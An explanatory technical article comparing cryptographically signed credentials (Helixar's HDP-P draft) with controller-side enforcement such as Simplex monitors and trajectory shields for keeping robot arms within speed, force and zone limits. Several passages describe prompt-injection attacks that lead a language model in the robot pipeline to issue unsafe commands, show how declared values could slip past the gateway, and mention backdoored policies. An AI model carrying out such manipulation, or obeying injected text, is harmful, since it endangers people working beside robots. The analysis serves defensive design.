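# Physical Safety Limits for Robots: Signed Credentials and Controller Enforcement

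## What is being compared?

A physical limit on a robot is a numerical bound on its motion or contact, such as a top speed in metres per second, a top force in newtons, or a region of space the robot must stay out of. On industrial arms, the limit is usually set in the arm's own controller, which compares the motion with the limit and slows or stops the arm when necessary. A newer proposal puts the limit in a signed credential, a data record that lists what a robot or an AI agent may do and carries a cryptographic signature, so that software can check the record before passing on a command.

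The proposal responds to a change in how robots' movements are chosen. Programmers used to set a robot arm's path in advance. Now a learned policy (a controller produced by training) may choose each movement from camera images, and a language model may choose the task. Nobody has reviewed these movements beforehand, so the question of who allowed them, and within what limits, arises while the robot is running.

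For example, a UR10e, an arm that Universal Robots sells for work alongside people, might pick and place parts in an assembly cell while someone works next to it. A signed credential could limit the arm to a speed of 0.25 m/s and a force of 50 N (about the weight of a 5 kg bag), and exclude it from the zone where the person stands. These values come from a sample record in Helixar Labs' *HDP-P* (2026), a draft specification for such credentials. Universal Robots' *UR10e User Manual* (2021) sets the same threshold for tool speed in manual mode, which an operator may exceed only temporarily, with a special hold-to-run function.

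### From an instruction to the motors

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the loop in which a robot works. Sensors measure the robot's body and surroundings, a model selects an action, a controller computes commands from that action, and motors apply them. The sensors then measure the result, and the loop starts again.

A robot run by learned models selects its actions in several stages. A person types an instruction, such as "put the brackets in the tray", and a planner, often a language model, breaks it into steps. For each step, a learned policy called a vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a language instruction and outputs robot actions. In *StairVLA* (2026), an action consists of seven numbers: three for the gripper's shift along each axis, three for its rotation about each axis, and one for its target opening. Conventional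 software calculates the joint angles that would give the gripper its new position and orientation, and a motion controller drives the motors towards those angles.

Each stage runs faster than the one above it. *LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots* (2026) gives the rates for a whole chain on a four-legged Unitree Go2. The language model produces an output about once a second, the planner below it runs at 10 Hz (ten times a second), the learned movement policy at 50 Hz, and the joint controller at 200 Hz. The lowest stage can run even faster on an industrial arm. The UR10e's control cycle lasts 2 ms (500 Hz), and Helixar Labs puts robot control loops in general at 1 kHz or more.

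VLAs are hard to fit into this chain. *Leap-VLA* (2026) puts the rate that reactive control needs at 20 to 50 Hz, and a model with billions of parameters wastes most of its computation if it runs that often. *NebulaVLA* (2026) addresses this by splitting the model into a planning part that runs at about 10 Hz and an action part that runs at about 20 Hz. Another remedy is to have the network predict a batch of actions, called a chunk, which the robot then executes one by one. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) gives the timing for a VLA named OpenVLA-OFT in simulation: the robot executes an action every 50 ms, but the network runs only once per eight actions, so 400 ms pass between its observations of the scene. Real hardware may also miss its nominal rate. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), a small physical arm received chunks of ten joint targets meant for 30 Hz, but the actual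 rate measured on the bench was 18.5 to 19.9 Hz.

These intervals matter for safety because the arm keeps moving through them. A tool travelling at 0.25 m/s covers the following distances between updates:

| Stage | Example | Time between updates | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Go2 quadruped | about 1 s | 250 mm |
| New chunk from a VLA | OpenVLA-OFT at 20 Hz | 400 ms | 100 mm |
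| Next action in the chunk | OpenVLA-OFT at 20 Hz | 50 ms | 12.5 mm |
| Learned movement policy | Go2 quadruped | 20 ms | 5 mm |
| Joint controller | Go2 quadruped | 5 ms | 1.25 mm |
| Arm control cycle | UR10e | 2 ms | 0.5 mm |

The rate can also change what a limit means. In trials on a real arm, StairVLA capped the shift in any single action at 0.05 m. The Fruit25 task ran at 8 Hz and the PushBlock task at 20 Hz, so the same cap allows up to 0.4 m/s in Fruit25 and 1 m/s in PushBlock, unless a separate joint-speed cap of 25 degrees per second holds the arm to a lower speed. Anyone checking an action against a limit in metres per second therefore has to know how fast the robot will play the actions out.

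### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short value of fixed size, according to lecture slides from Rivier University. With a well-designed function, changing one digit of the message gives a different value, and finding a second message with the same value is infeasible in practice. Helixar Labs uses a hash to tie a credential to a particular learned policy. The credential contains the hash of the policy's weights (the numbers that training produced), and software recomputes the hash from the policy now loaded on the robot. A mismatch means somebody has swapped or altered the policy. A hash alone doesn't show who created it, though, since anyone can compute one.

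A message authentication code adds a secret key, which sender and receiver must both hold beforehand. According to *Message Authentication Codes MAC*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the code assures the receiver that the message is intact and came from the claimed source. Because either party could have produced the code, it cannot prove to an outsider which of them did.

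A digital signature removes that ambiguity with a pair of keys. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public one, which lets anybody check a signature but not make one. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* names three uses: detecting unauthorised changes, authenticating the signer, and showing a third party that the signature is the signer's. After an accident in the assembly cell, an investigator could establish that "0.25 m/s" was signed for that arm with a given key and that the number had not changed since. The investigator would need other evidence to determine whether 0.25 m/s was a sensible speed and whether the arm kept to it.

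### Where the numbers sit and what stops the arm

The credential is a text record, and 0.25 and 50 are two of its fields. It also contains a list of permitted actions (pick, place, open the grip, close the grip), the arm's serial number and the names of the zones to avoid. Changing either number requires a new signature from the issuer, the person or system whose key signs the credential. Gateway software reads and checks the credential before passing a command towards the robot. Helixar Labs places this check at the planning level, on a timescale of 10 to 100 ms, and rules out putting it in the fast control loop.

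In Helixar's *HDP-P Physical Safety Demo*, a language model writes out a target zone, a force and a speed for each action. The gateway compares these declared values with the signed limits before the arm moves. If the force or speed is too high, the gateway withholds the command and the arm does not start. Other equipment has to stop an arm that is already moving, and Helixar Labs requires emergency stops to work independently of the credential check.

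The arm has its own safety configuration for the same numbers, with separate entries for tool speed, tool force, elbow speed and many other settings. Universal Robots makes the integrator, the firm or person who builds the arm into the cell, responsible for setting them after a risk assessment and for keeping unauthorised people out with a password. The arm loses power as soon as someone unlocks the settings, and it cannot start again until that person applies or reverts the changes. A short checksum on the screen, for example BF4B, changes whenever the settings do, so that a worker can notice an alteration before going near the robot. The checksum is much weaker than a signature because it depends only on the safety settings and does not show who changed them.

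The arm's safety system reads this second set of numbers while the arm moves. The system is safety-rated, which means its makers designed it to a functional-safety standard that limits the rate of dangerous failures and had it assessed against that standard. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* lists its class as performance level d. A learned policy does not gain this rating by running on the same arm. When the motion nears a limit, the controller first tries to slow the arm or make a protective stop. If the arm still exceeds the limit, the safety system triggers a Stop Category 0, which immediately cuts power to the motors and leaves the joint brakes to hold the arm.

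The excluded zone shows how much the two records can differ. Helixar Labs' sample credential gives only the zone's name, "zone_personnel_A", so the coordinates must come from somewhere else. The UR10e has no named zones. It has up to eight safety planes, each of which closes off everything on its far side. The planes restrict the tool and, if the integrator chooses, the elbow, but Universal Robots warns that other parts of the arm may still cross them. Planes also cannot exclude a box in the middle of the workspace without excluding all the space behind one of its faces.

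Helixar Labs' authorisation procedure also has no step that copies the signed 0.25 m/s limit into the safety configuration. An integrator might have set the tool limit at 0.5 m/s for an earlier job. A command that declares 0.2 m/s would then pass the gateway, and if a fault or a badly scaled action made the tool move at 0.4 m/s, the safety system would not react because the speed would still be below its configured limit.

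### Fixed limits and limits that depend on the state

"Never above 0.25 m/s" is a fixed limit, which can be checked by comparing the arm's speed with one number, wherever the person is. "Slow enough to stop before reaching the person" depends on the state, meaning the positions and speeds of the arm and the person at that moment.

A system can meet a safety requirement now and still be unable to avoid violating it later. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on controllers that override other controllers, gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit the wall, so it meets the requirement, but it can no longer avoid hitting it, because stopping in two feet would take a deceleration of nearly 170 times gravity. Hobbs and colleagues call all the states that meet the requirement now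 the constraint set. A safe set is a part of the constraint set that the system never leaves once it is inside. Which states belong to the safe set depends on the controller and the brakes as well as on the wall.

For the arm the arithmetic is short. If it moves at speed v, takes a time t to react and then brakes with a steady deceleration a, it covers a distance of

v·t + v²/(2a)

before it stands still. Suppose that it reacts in 0.1 s and needs another 0.3 s to stop from 0.25 m/s. It travels 25 mm while reacting and 37.5 mm while braking, 62.5 mm in all. If a hand is 50 mm away in the arm's path, the arm will reach it without ever breaking its fixed limit. If the nearest person is across the room, the same limit slows the work and prevents no collision.

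Some of the UR10e's limits depend on its current state. An integrator can cap its stopping time at, say, 300 ms, and the controller then lowers the speed so that the arm can always stop within that time. The arm can also switch to stricter limits when it crosses a set plane in space or receives a signal from outside equipment. A credential could hold a rule about stopping distance as easily as it holds a number, but software would need live positions and speeds each time it applied the rule. Helixar Labs' sample has a field for top speed but none for distance from a person.

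### The case for each placement

Helixar Labs argues that credentials would fill a gap in existing robot software. Systems such as ROS 2, a widely used framework for connecting robot programs, can authenticate the machines on a network, but they do not establish who told the language model to tell the VLA to move the arm. An attacker who slips text into the language model's input can produce a slow, gentle movement that puts a part in the wrong bin, and a controller that checks only speed, force and position would not block it. A credential that lists the permitted actions can give the gateway a basis for blocking the movement, and it leaves a record of who authorised what. Credentials can also be specific to a task, so an issuer can sign one limit for a job beside people and another for a job in an empty cell, without powering off the arm and editing its safety settings each time.

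The argument for the controller is that it receives measured values throughout the motion and can change the command, whereas a permission check made beforehand has only the declared values. The controller can also treat the learned policy as a black box. Hobbs and colleagues point out that checking the safety mechanism does not become harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the check when they replace that controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that assurance for robots that use VLAs should come from the architecture around the model rather than from trying to make the model itself the trusted core. Simplex architectures and shields are two such designs. The guarantee depends on a mathematical model of how the machine moves, and Hobbs and colleagues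 say it lapses if the real machine departs far enough from that mathematical model.

Their opening example comes from aviation. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 went into a dive. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system relied on the aircraft's motion and did not consider who was flying or on whose orders.

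A robot cell can have one layer that authorises motion and another that restrains it. Universal Robots' *Testing Agentic Physical AI on UR Cobots* describes a trial in which an AI agent coordinated four of the company's arms through a provisional standard for connecting agents to equipment. Each device declared its bounds to the agent, and the arms' own safety system remained in control beneath this layer. Universal Robots does not describe those bounds as signed. It sees a modest benefit in the upper layer, since the agent may stop earlier or never reach the point where the safety system has to act.

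## How does a signed credential carry a physical limit?

HDP-P, the Helixar Labs draft with the 0.25 m/s limit for a UR10e, extends a more general protocol called Human Delegation Provenance (HDP). An HDP record lists who asked for a task, what that person allowed the agents to do, and which agents handled it. HDP-P adds the Embodied Delegation Token, a block of fields about the robot and its motion. The result is a signed credential in JSON, a text format that gives every value a name.

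### The fields of the credential

Helixar Labs writes the two limits as `"force_limit_n": 50` and `"max_velocity_ms": 0.25`. The field names end with the units, but neither field specifies where on the arm its limit applies. An integrator could not tell from the credential whether the velocity limit is for the UR10e's tool or its elbow. The 50 N limit could apply to how hard the gripper squeezes a part or how hard the arm pushes against a person.

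The sample identifies the robot by model, serial number (SN-88421) and workspace (assembly cell 3). A serial number is only as trustworthy as whatever reports it to the gateway, so Helixar Labs recommends tying the number to a security chip that can prove its identity cryptographically. A network address without such proof gives a weaker guarantee.

Besides the hash of the policy's weights, the block contains the name of the training run and a flag indicating that the policy passed validation in simulation. Helixar Labs presents the hash as a defence against both a later swap of the policy and tampering during training, where an attacker plants behaviour that appears only under some trigger. The hash helps against tampering during training only if the issuer took it from a clean copy. If the attacker had already altered the policy, the credential will contain the hash of the tampered version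 and the comparison will succeed. The weights also don't fix how fast the robot moves. If someone raises the rate at which the robot plays out its actions, the arm can move faster while the hash stays the same.

Three more fields control whether an agent may pass the task on to other robots or agents, how many times, and to whom. The sample forbids passing the task on.

Helixar Labs also sorts actions into classes by how reversible they are. The credential sets the highest class allowed, which is 1 in the sample.

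| Class | Meaning | Helixar Labs' examples | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully reversible | Reading a sensor, holding position | An ordinary HDP record |
| 1 | Reversible with effort | Pick and place, opening a door | A valid HDP-P credential and a log entry |
| 2 | Irreversible in normal conditions | Cutting material, dispensing fluid | The credential, plus a person's confirmation before the action |
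| 3 | Irreversible and potentially harmful | Surgical incision, high-force contact with tissue | Explicit permission in the credential, plus confirmation by two people |

The class is a separate restriction from the speed and force limits. Dispensing fluid is Class 2 however gently the arm does it.

The signature protects these fields only if it covers them, and Helixar's documents differ on which fields it covers. Helixar Labs' *HDP* (2026), the page for the base protocol, tells the verifier to check the signature against the header, the principal (the person who authorised the task) and the scope. In the HDP-P sample, the block with the physical limits is separate from those three parts, so software that followed the base page exactly would accept a record in which someone had changed 0.25 to 2.5 after signing. *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026), a later draft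 of the base protocol, tells the verifier to include every field except the signature itself and the list of agents, so the signature would cover the limits.

### One command through the procedure

Suppose the planner in the assembly cell commands the arm to pick up a bracket at 0.2 m/s with a force of 20 N, and a person has already signed the credential. Under Helixar Labs' procedure, the gateway first verifies the signature and checks the policy hash against the running policy. It then checks that the class of the requested action falls within the permitted scope. If any check fails, the gateway rejects the command.

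Next the gateway classifies the action, which it must do using the robot's actual surroundings, not a simulation. Picking up a bracket is Class 1, so the valid credential is enough. For a Class 2 action, the gateway would ask the person to confirm and bring the robot to a safe stop if no answer came in time. Before passing the command on, the gateway logs the time, the class, any confirmations, and the hashes of the credential and the policy. Helixar Labs also recommends, but doesn't require, that the gateway check with the issuer at intervals whether the credential has been revoked, and again immediately before any Class 2 or 3 action.

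No step in this procedure explicitly compares the command's 0.2 m/s with the credential's 0.25 m/s. An implementer could read the comparison into the check on "permitted action scope", because the limits are in a group of fields with that name, but Helixar Labs mentions only the class of action there. One of its hypothetical scenarios also leaves out the comparison. A VLA misreads a scene and produces a high-speed move towards a bay where sensors show a person. The credential limits the arm to 0.25 m/s and excludes the zone, but the gateway stops the move because it classifies it as Class 2, based on the person's presence, and waits for confirmation. The gateway therefore needs access to the sensor data and a rule for assigning a class based on a person's position. Helixar Labs requires the classification but gives no such rule.

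### What the gateway compares with the limit

Helixar's published software does check numerical limits. The PyPI documentation for *hdp-physical*, the Python version of the package, lists five checks by the gateway: whether the credential's signature is valid, whether the action's class exceeds the ceiling, whether the credential prohibits a Class 3 action, whether the target zone is excluded, and whether force or speed exceeds its limit.

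In the documentation's example, the gateway checks the force and speed declared in the command. The credential allows a robot arm 45 N and 0.5 m/s, and the command contains a description ("pick box from left"), a force of 5 N and a speed of 0.2 m/s. The gateway function takes the command, the credential and the issuer's public key. It has no input for sensor readings or the arm's current state, so it can only compare the declared values with the credential's limits. The TypeScript version, documented at Pkg Stats' *@helixar_ai/hdp-physical*, passes the same fields in the same way.

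Whether a declared value limits the arm's motion depends on how it is used after approval. If the arm's driver uses the 0.2 m/s the gateway approved as its speed setting, the check restricts the motion to the extent that the arm follows its settings. If a VLA then chooses the movements from camera images, nothing in the example keeps those movements within the approved speed. Force is harder to declare in advance than speed, because contact force depends on what the arm runs into as well as on the command.

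Helixar's demo attacks the gateway with text that makes the language model issue a command declaring 50 N and 2.0 m/s in a zone called human-workspace. The limits are 35 N and 0.4 m/s. The gateway blocks the command at the check for prohibited Class 3 actions, which comes before the force and speed checks, so the demo doesn't test those. Helixar lists the same declared force, speed and zone as the triggers for Class 3. If an attacker instead made the model declare 20 N, 0.2 m/s and a permitted zone, the gateway would approve the command, based on the listed checks.

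The signature check wouldn't stop this attacker either. The PyPI page describes it as catching an unsigned command from a manipulated language model, but in the example only the credential is signed, not the command. A manipulated model inside the authorised pipeline can send its commands under the same valid credential, which is why the attack in the demo passes the signature check.

*Guards Reference*, the documentation of another robot-safety library, includes a sample check that reads three force components from a force-torque sensor, computes their combined magnitude and rejects the action if it exceeds 50 N. Helixar Labs' sample credential sets the same limit, but this check uses the measured force on the arm, regardless of what the command declared. It can respond only after that force occurs, so it can't prevent the first moment of contact, and it makes no comparison when the sensor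 provides no reading.

Helixar's package also departs from its own specification in several places:

| Subject | Specification | Package documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the force limit | `force_limit_n` | `max_force_n` |
| Identity of the robot | Includes a serial number | Type, model and workspace, with no serial number in the example |
| Policy hash | Gateway must compare it with the running policy | Credential contains it, but the listed checks do not include the comparison |
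| Permitted actions | Part of the credential | Part of the credential, but absent from the listed checks |
| Revocation | Recommended | Absent from the listed checks |

Because the force limit has two names, software could miss it even when everyone acts in good faith. Software that looks for `max_force_n` won't find it in a credential written to the specification, and the documentation doesn't specify whether the gateway then refuses the command or proceeds without a force limit. The credential also lacks a serial number, so in a fleet, two arms of the same model in the same workspace would both match it.

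### What the signature proves

A valid signature shows which key was used to sign the record. Dalugoda allows a system to sign on a human's behalf. If planning software holds the private key, the signature proves only that the software issued the record, and someone must still establish what the human asked for. A thief with the key can also produce valid signatures.

The signature reveals edits and also binds the fields it covers to one another. The limit is in the same signed record as the robot's serial number and workspace, so moving it from one arm's credential to another's would invalidate a signature. A gateway that checks those fields can therefore establish which robot, workspace and actions the limit was meant for.

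If the issuer meant 0.25 but typed 2.5, the signature on 2.5 is still valid. Helixar Labs similarly warns developers not to feed the text fields of an HDP record to a language model unchecked, because a signature shows that nobody has altered the text, but the text may still contain a malicious instruction.

Dalugoda writes that a valid record also "does not establish that an action occurred". HDP records can include each agent's summary of its own work, but Dalugoda warns that such a summary is only as reliable as the agent and recommends that a component outside the agent's control write it instead. HDP-P's mandatory log entries don't include the arm's speed or force, so an investigator would have to get those from the controller's data.

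### A dispute over refusing commands

In October 2026 Dalugoda changed the purpose of HDP. Earlier versions let software check a record before an action and refuse the action if the check failed. The new draft forbids using an HDP record as an input to any access decision. A missing or invalid record becomes a finding for the auditor, and the service must not deny a request because of it. Dalugoda also removed revocation and pre-action expiry checks.

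He credits the change to a reviewer, Alan Karp, who objected that checking the record before an action would add a second access-control mechanism to the system. A second mechanism gives attackers another way in, and its refusals can register as faults that the first mechanism was not built to handle.

HDP-P relies on a use of HDP records that the new draft prohibits. Its credentials must be valid HDP records, and its gateway must reject a command when verification fails. HDP-P is still at version 0.1, from March 2026, so the two documents now contradict each other. Dalugoda suggests that the same record-keeping could carry "physical-world command chains" under a separate set of rules, but he leaves those rules out of the draft. One fix would be to put the limit in a credential designed for granting access and keep the HDP record for the audit. The draft already describes how to carry HDP's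 content inside such credentials.

### Narrowing a limit on the way down

When a coordinating agent hands part of a job to another agent, the limit has to go with it, and the coordinator should be able to tighten the limit but never loosen it. HDP doesn't support this. To pass on less authority than it received, an agent must ask the issuer for a new record. HDP-P's delegation fields specify who may receive the task, but not what happens to the 0.25 m/s limit.

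Kroehl (2026), in *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)*, an internet-draft for AI agents in general, has such a rule: a delegated upper bound must be less than or equal to the bound in the parent credential. The draft defines no field for speed, but issuers may add their own. Suppose a plant engineer signs a credential that gives a coordinating agent a maximum of 0.5 m/s and allows two levels of delegation. The coordinator gives the planner for one cell a credential for 0.25 m/s, because a person works there. The planner then gives an agent that handles glass parts a credential for 0.2 m/s. The gateway retrieves the parent credentials and confirms that

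0.2 ≤ 0.25 ≤ 0.5.

If the planner had written 0.3 m/s instead, the gateway would have to reject the credential, because the planner can't grant more than its own 0.25 m/s, even though the engineer's 0.5 m/s limit would allow that speed. The planner can't leave the speed out either, because a required limit in the parent credential must reappear in the child. If the agent for glass parts tried to delegate further, it would exceed the permitted delegation depth.

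Some physical limits become stricter as they grow, so a "less than or equal" test doesn't work for them. A minimum distance from a person may increase but not decrease as it passes down the chain, and a list of excluded zones may gain entries but not lose them. Kroehl defines the comparison for upper bounds, rates, lists of permitted things, and periods of validity, and requires the gateway to reject anything it cannot compare. Anyone adapting the draft to robots would have to define the other comparisons. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, also note that the test for narrowing depends on the domain.

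In their example, a coordinating agent has a holiday budget of 5,000 US dollars and gives a flight-booking agent 1,500 of it. Unlike a budget, a physical limit isn't used up when an agent applies force. Two agents, each controlling its own arm, could both receive the full 50 N limit. If both arms pushed the same object in the same direction with 50 N, the total force on it would be 100 N, though neither agent would have exceeded its credential.

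### Other formats

SROS2, the tool for ROS 2's security permissions, enforces which programs may publish or subscribe, according to *ECM Contracts* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026). A program with permission to publish speed commands can therefore publish any speed, so the limit has to be enforced elsewhere. In *AffectGuard-HRI*, a hobby project for social robots on ROS 2, a separate stage clamps every command to a fixed maximum speed before it reaches the motors.

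Qin and colleagues propose contracts for robot software modules, which a checker compares before deployment. A contract can include a physical quantity, such as a distance. In one of their scenarios, a module that hands objects to people needs permission to work within 0.5 m of a person, and the checker would find that the robot's current policy doesn't grant it. The checker runs only before deployment, so another component has to measure the distance while the robot moves. In tests on documented ROS failures, the contracts predicted 10 of 32 in one collection and 10 of 16 in another, but none of those predictions came from the permission part of the contract. Qin and colleagues call that part "forward-looking", with no documented failure to support it yet.

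RCAN's *Physical AI Safety* describes a protocol for robot commands whose enforced numbers are confidence levels. A robot's configuration might require 0.90 for handling objects, and the dispatch software blocks the action if the model's reported confidence is lower. That confidence is a declared value, because the model supplies it. The configuration can also require a signed approval from a person. The sample configuration mentions a speed, 0.5 m/s, only in a comment explaining why movement near people needs that approval. RCAN reports that the mechanisms run on physical robots and that measurements of rejection rates and delays are still in progress.

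In Kroehl's draft, the "relying party" enforces the limits. This is the service that receives an agent's request, which for a robot would be the gateway. The draft's ready-made limits cover money, internet domains and the rate of actions. It also adds a small language for checking individual transactions. The language supports ranges but only whole numbers, so 0.25 m/s would have to be written as 250 mm/s. Kroehl allows these checks to use only the credential and the request, because two verifiers must always reach the same result from the same inputs. A check could therefore use a live speed reading only if someone first wrote it into the request.

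The project most similar to HDP-P is the SINT Protocol, an open-source project whose signed credentials carry limits on speed, force and location. According to the project description at Glama's *SINT Protocol*, a gateway checks these limits before a command runs, and agents can pass on narrower credentials. When a sensor that detects people in the workspace is active, the gateway requires one level higher approval, so a robot movement that normally needs review would need a human decision. The speed limit in the credential stays the same.

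### Standards, tests and deployments

Helixar Labs places HDP-P above ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066, which covers robots that work alongside people. It says HDP-P does not address low-level safety systems or replace certification, and it keeps the check out of the 1 kHz control loop. It calls HDP-P "necessary but not sufficient" for safe physical AI. "Necessary" is too strong in general, because an arm can stay within its configured speed and force without a signature. The case for HDP-P is stronger where an outsider can influence the robot's instructions.

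The published results come from Helixar itself, and none of its accounts cites an independent test. In the abstract of the research paper on HDP-P, Dalugoda reports that the gateway blocked unauthorised Class 3 actions in under 100 ms in a simulated manipulation task while an attacker was injecting instructions. The gateway acts before the arm starts, so the arm does not move during that delay. The abstract gives no result for an arm that exceeds its declared speed. Helixar's *When AI Agents Control Physical Systems* (2026) confirms that the actuators in the public demo are simulated too. The article describes the protocol as "deployed now" but names no robot or site that uses it.

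## How does a controller hold a learned policy within a limit?

After a gateway passes on a command, a controller closer to the motors has to keep the learned policy's movements within the limit. A Simplex architecture gives control of the arm to a simpler controller. A trajectory shield lets each short movement start only if the arm can still stop afterwards, and a barrier filter changes the command. All three methods depend on knowing the arm's stopping distance.

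### The braking inequality

Suppose a tool is moving straight towards a plane that it must not cross, a distance d away. It stays on the permitted side if the stopping distance, calculated as before from speed v, reaction time t and deceleration a, is no greater than d:

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d.

For d = 0.1 m, a = 5 m/s² and t = 0.01 s, the highest speed that satisfies this is about 0.95 m/s. At that speed, the tool covers 9.5 mm before the brakes act and about 90 mm while braking. An arm that took 0.1 s to react and braked at 0.83 m/s² could approach at no more than 0.33 m/s from the same distance.

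The permitted speed falls as the tool gets closer:

| Distance to the plane | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 100 mm | 0.95 m/s |
| 50 mm | 0.66 m/s |
| 20 mm | 0.40 m/s |
| 10 mm | 0.27 m/s |
| 5 mm | 0.18 m/s |
| 0 mm | 0 m/s |

Clamping the speed to a constant, as AffectGuard-HRI does, doesn't keep the tool behind the boundary plane. If the clamp is 0.25 m/s and the policy keeps commanding forward motion from 100 mm away, the tool crosses the plane after 0.4 s. The controller has to start braking while the tool still has room to stop, which at 0.25 m/s takes just under 9 mm.

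### Simplex: switching to a fallback

A Simplex architecture has an untrusted controller (here the learned policy), a trusted fallback controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes the switching rule for a ground rover whose fallback brakes as hard as it can. This fallback can prevent a collision only if it takes over while the rover's braking distance, v²/(2a), is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle, where v is the rover's speed and a is its maximum deceleration. The states that meet this condition form the fallback's safe set. In each control period, the monitor predicts the state the rover would reach by the next period under the policy's command, and it switches to the fallback if that state is outside the safe set.

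The same rule works for the tool. Suppose the control period is 10 ms, the tool is 100 mm from the plane and moving towards it at 0.90 m/s, and the policy commands an acceleration of 5 m/s² towards the plane. One period later the tool would be moving at 0.95 m/s with 90.75 mm left. Braking from there takes 90.25 mm, so the monitor allows the command. The policy then repeats the command. The tool would now reach 1.0 m/s with 81 mm left but need 100 mm to stop, so the monitor rejects the command. The fallback brakes from 0.95 m/s, and the tool stops 0.5 mm before the plane.

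If the monitor had allowed that second command, the tool would still have been on the permitted side of the limit but, like the car two feet from the wall, unable to stop in time. The monitor therefore has to check both that the next position is allowed and that the tool can still stop in time from there.

A formula describes the safe set for one tool and one plane, but there may be no such formula for a six-joint arm among several obstacles. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative, in which the monitor simulates the fallback from the predicted state. It accepts the policy's command if the simulated motion stays within the limit and ends in a known safe state, such as a standstill. This shifts computation from the design stage to every control period, and the prediction becomes less reliable as the simulated recovery gets longer.

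The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the policy. Phan and colleagues write that in the traditional form of Simplex, the fallback keeps control permanently, so one bad command would end the job. Returning control at the first opportunity is safe as long as the monitor keeps checking every command. However, the policy may then accelerate and the fallback brake in alternating periods, and this chatter wears out the actuators.

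Phan and colleagues propose two conditions for switching back to the learned policy. The monitor can simulate the policy for a number of periods and return control only if it would accept every command. Or it can wait until the state is a set distance from the point where it would switch to the fallback again. The second condition would leave the tool stuck, because a fallback that only brakes stops it next to the plane and never moves it away. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a minimum dwell time, which gives the fallback time to stabilise the robot before the learned controller resumes.

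### Black-Box Simplex: checking the fallback at runtime

Ordinary Simplex usually requires a proof, made in advance, that the fallback is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace this proof with checks during operation. The fallback can then be a neural network, and it can sometimes be wrong. Each control period has five steps:

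1. The learned policy proposes a command.
2. The fallback proposes a sequence that starts with this command and then brings the machine to safety.
3. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. If disturbances are possible, it computes all the states that could result.
4. If every state is acceptable, the monitor stores the new sequence. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
5. The machine executes the first command of the stored sequence, and the monitor deletes that command from the sequence.

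When only one command is left, the machine repeats it indefinitely, so that command has to be safe to repeat. For an arm, staying still is usually safe. Aircraft can't stop in flight, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest ending each aircraft's sequence in a circle that doesn't intersect the others.

The proof of safety requires a safe sequence at the start and a monitor that never accepts an unsafe one. It does not depend on how the policy or the fallback behaves. If either produces nonsense, or the check takes too long, the machine continues with the stored sequence.

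A monitor that rejected everything would also meet the conditions of this proof, but the machine would never do any work. Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem giving the conditions under which the policy keeps full control. Each of the policy's commands must leave at least one safe sequence of commands to follow, the fallback must find such a sequence whenever one exists, and the monitor must accept every safe sequence. In a simulation, neural networks flew 15 aircraft across a circle. Two aircraft collided without the check, while all 15 stayed at least 1,500 feet apart with it.

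### The trajectory shield: a stop after every step

A trajectory shield applies nearly the same idea to a robot arm, always with a complete stop as the continuation. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) describes one for a six-joint arm on a table where a person is also working, tested in simulation with recorded human movements. The learned policy chooses target joint positions at a low rate, such as 5 Hz, while the shield runs at a high rate, such as 250 Hz. At those rates the shield makes 50 checks per action, so it can respond if the person moves after the policy has chosen its target.

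At each check, the shield plans a short step towards the target, adds a complete stop, and verifies the two together. If they pass, the arm takes the step; otherwise, it executes the stop verified at the last successful check.

Suppose the tool is 100 mm from the plane and moving toward it at a constant 0.95 m/s. A 10 ms step followed by a stop would cover 99.75 mm, so the controller allows the step. The tool is then 90.5 mm from the plane, and another step and stop would again cover 99.75 mm, so the controller rejects the second step. It instead executes the stop it verified one period earlier, which starts from the tool's current position and brings the tool to rest 0.25 mm before the plane.

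The guarantee has no time limit, and the proof is by induction:

- At the start, the arm is at a standstill in a safe place, so staying there is a verified stop.
- Suppose that at the beginning of some period the shield has a verified stop that starts from the arm's current state. If the next step and its new stop pass the check, the arm takes the step, and the shield has a verified stop from the state it reaches. If they fail, the arm begins the old stop, and the rest of that stop is still verified.
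- In both cases the shield has a verified stop at the beginning of the next period, and therefore in every later period.

The calculation takes time, so Thumm and Althoff's shield prepares the next stop one period ahead, while the arm executes the current step. The stop follows the same path as the intended movement, only slower, so the arm doesn't move somewhere unexpected and can resume from where it stopped. Ordinary movements use lower acceleration limits, while stops use the manufacturer's physical limits, which shortens the braking distance.

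A person is harder to avoid than a plane because people move. Thumm and Althoff assume that no human joint moves faster than 2 m/s. The shield computes all the space the person could occupy before the arm stops and requires the arm's path to stay clear of it. This adds 2(t + v/a) to the distance the tool needs. If the person is 100 mm away, the highest safe speed drops from 0.95 m/s to about 0.19 m/s. The shield guarantees that the arm will be at rest before any contact, so a person can still walk into it once it has stopped. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version that also permits contact with a moving arm if the energy is low enough.

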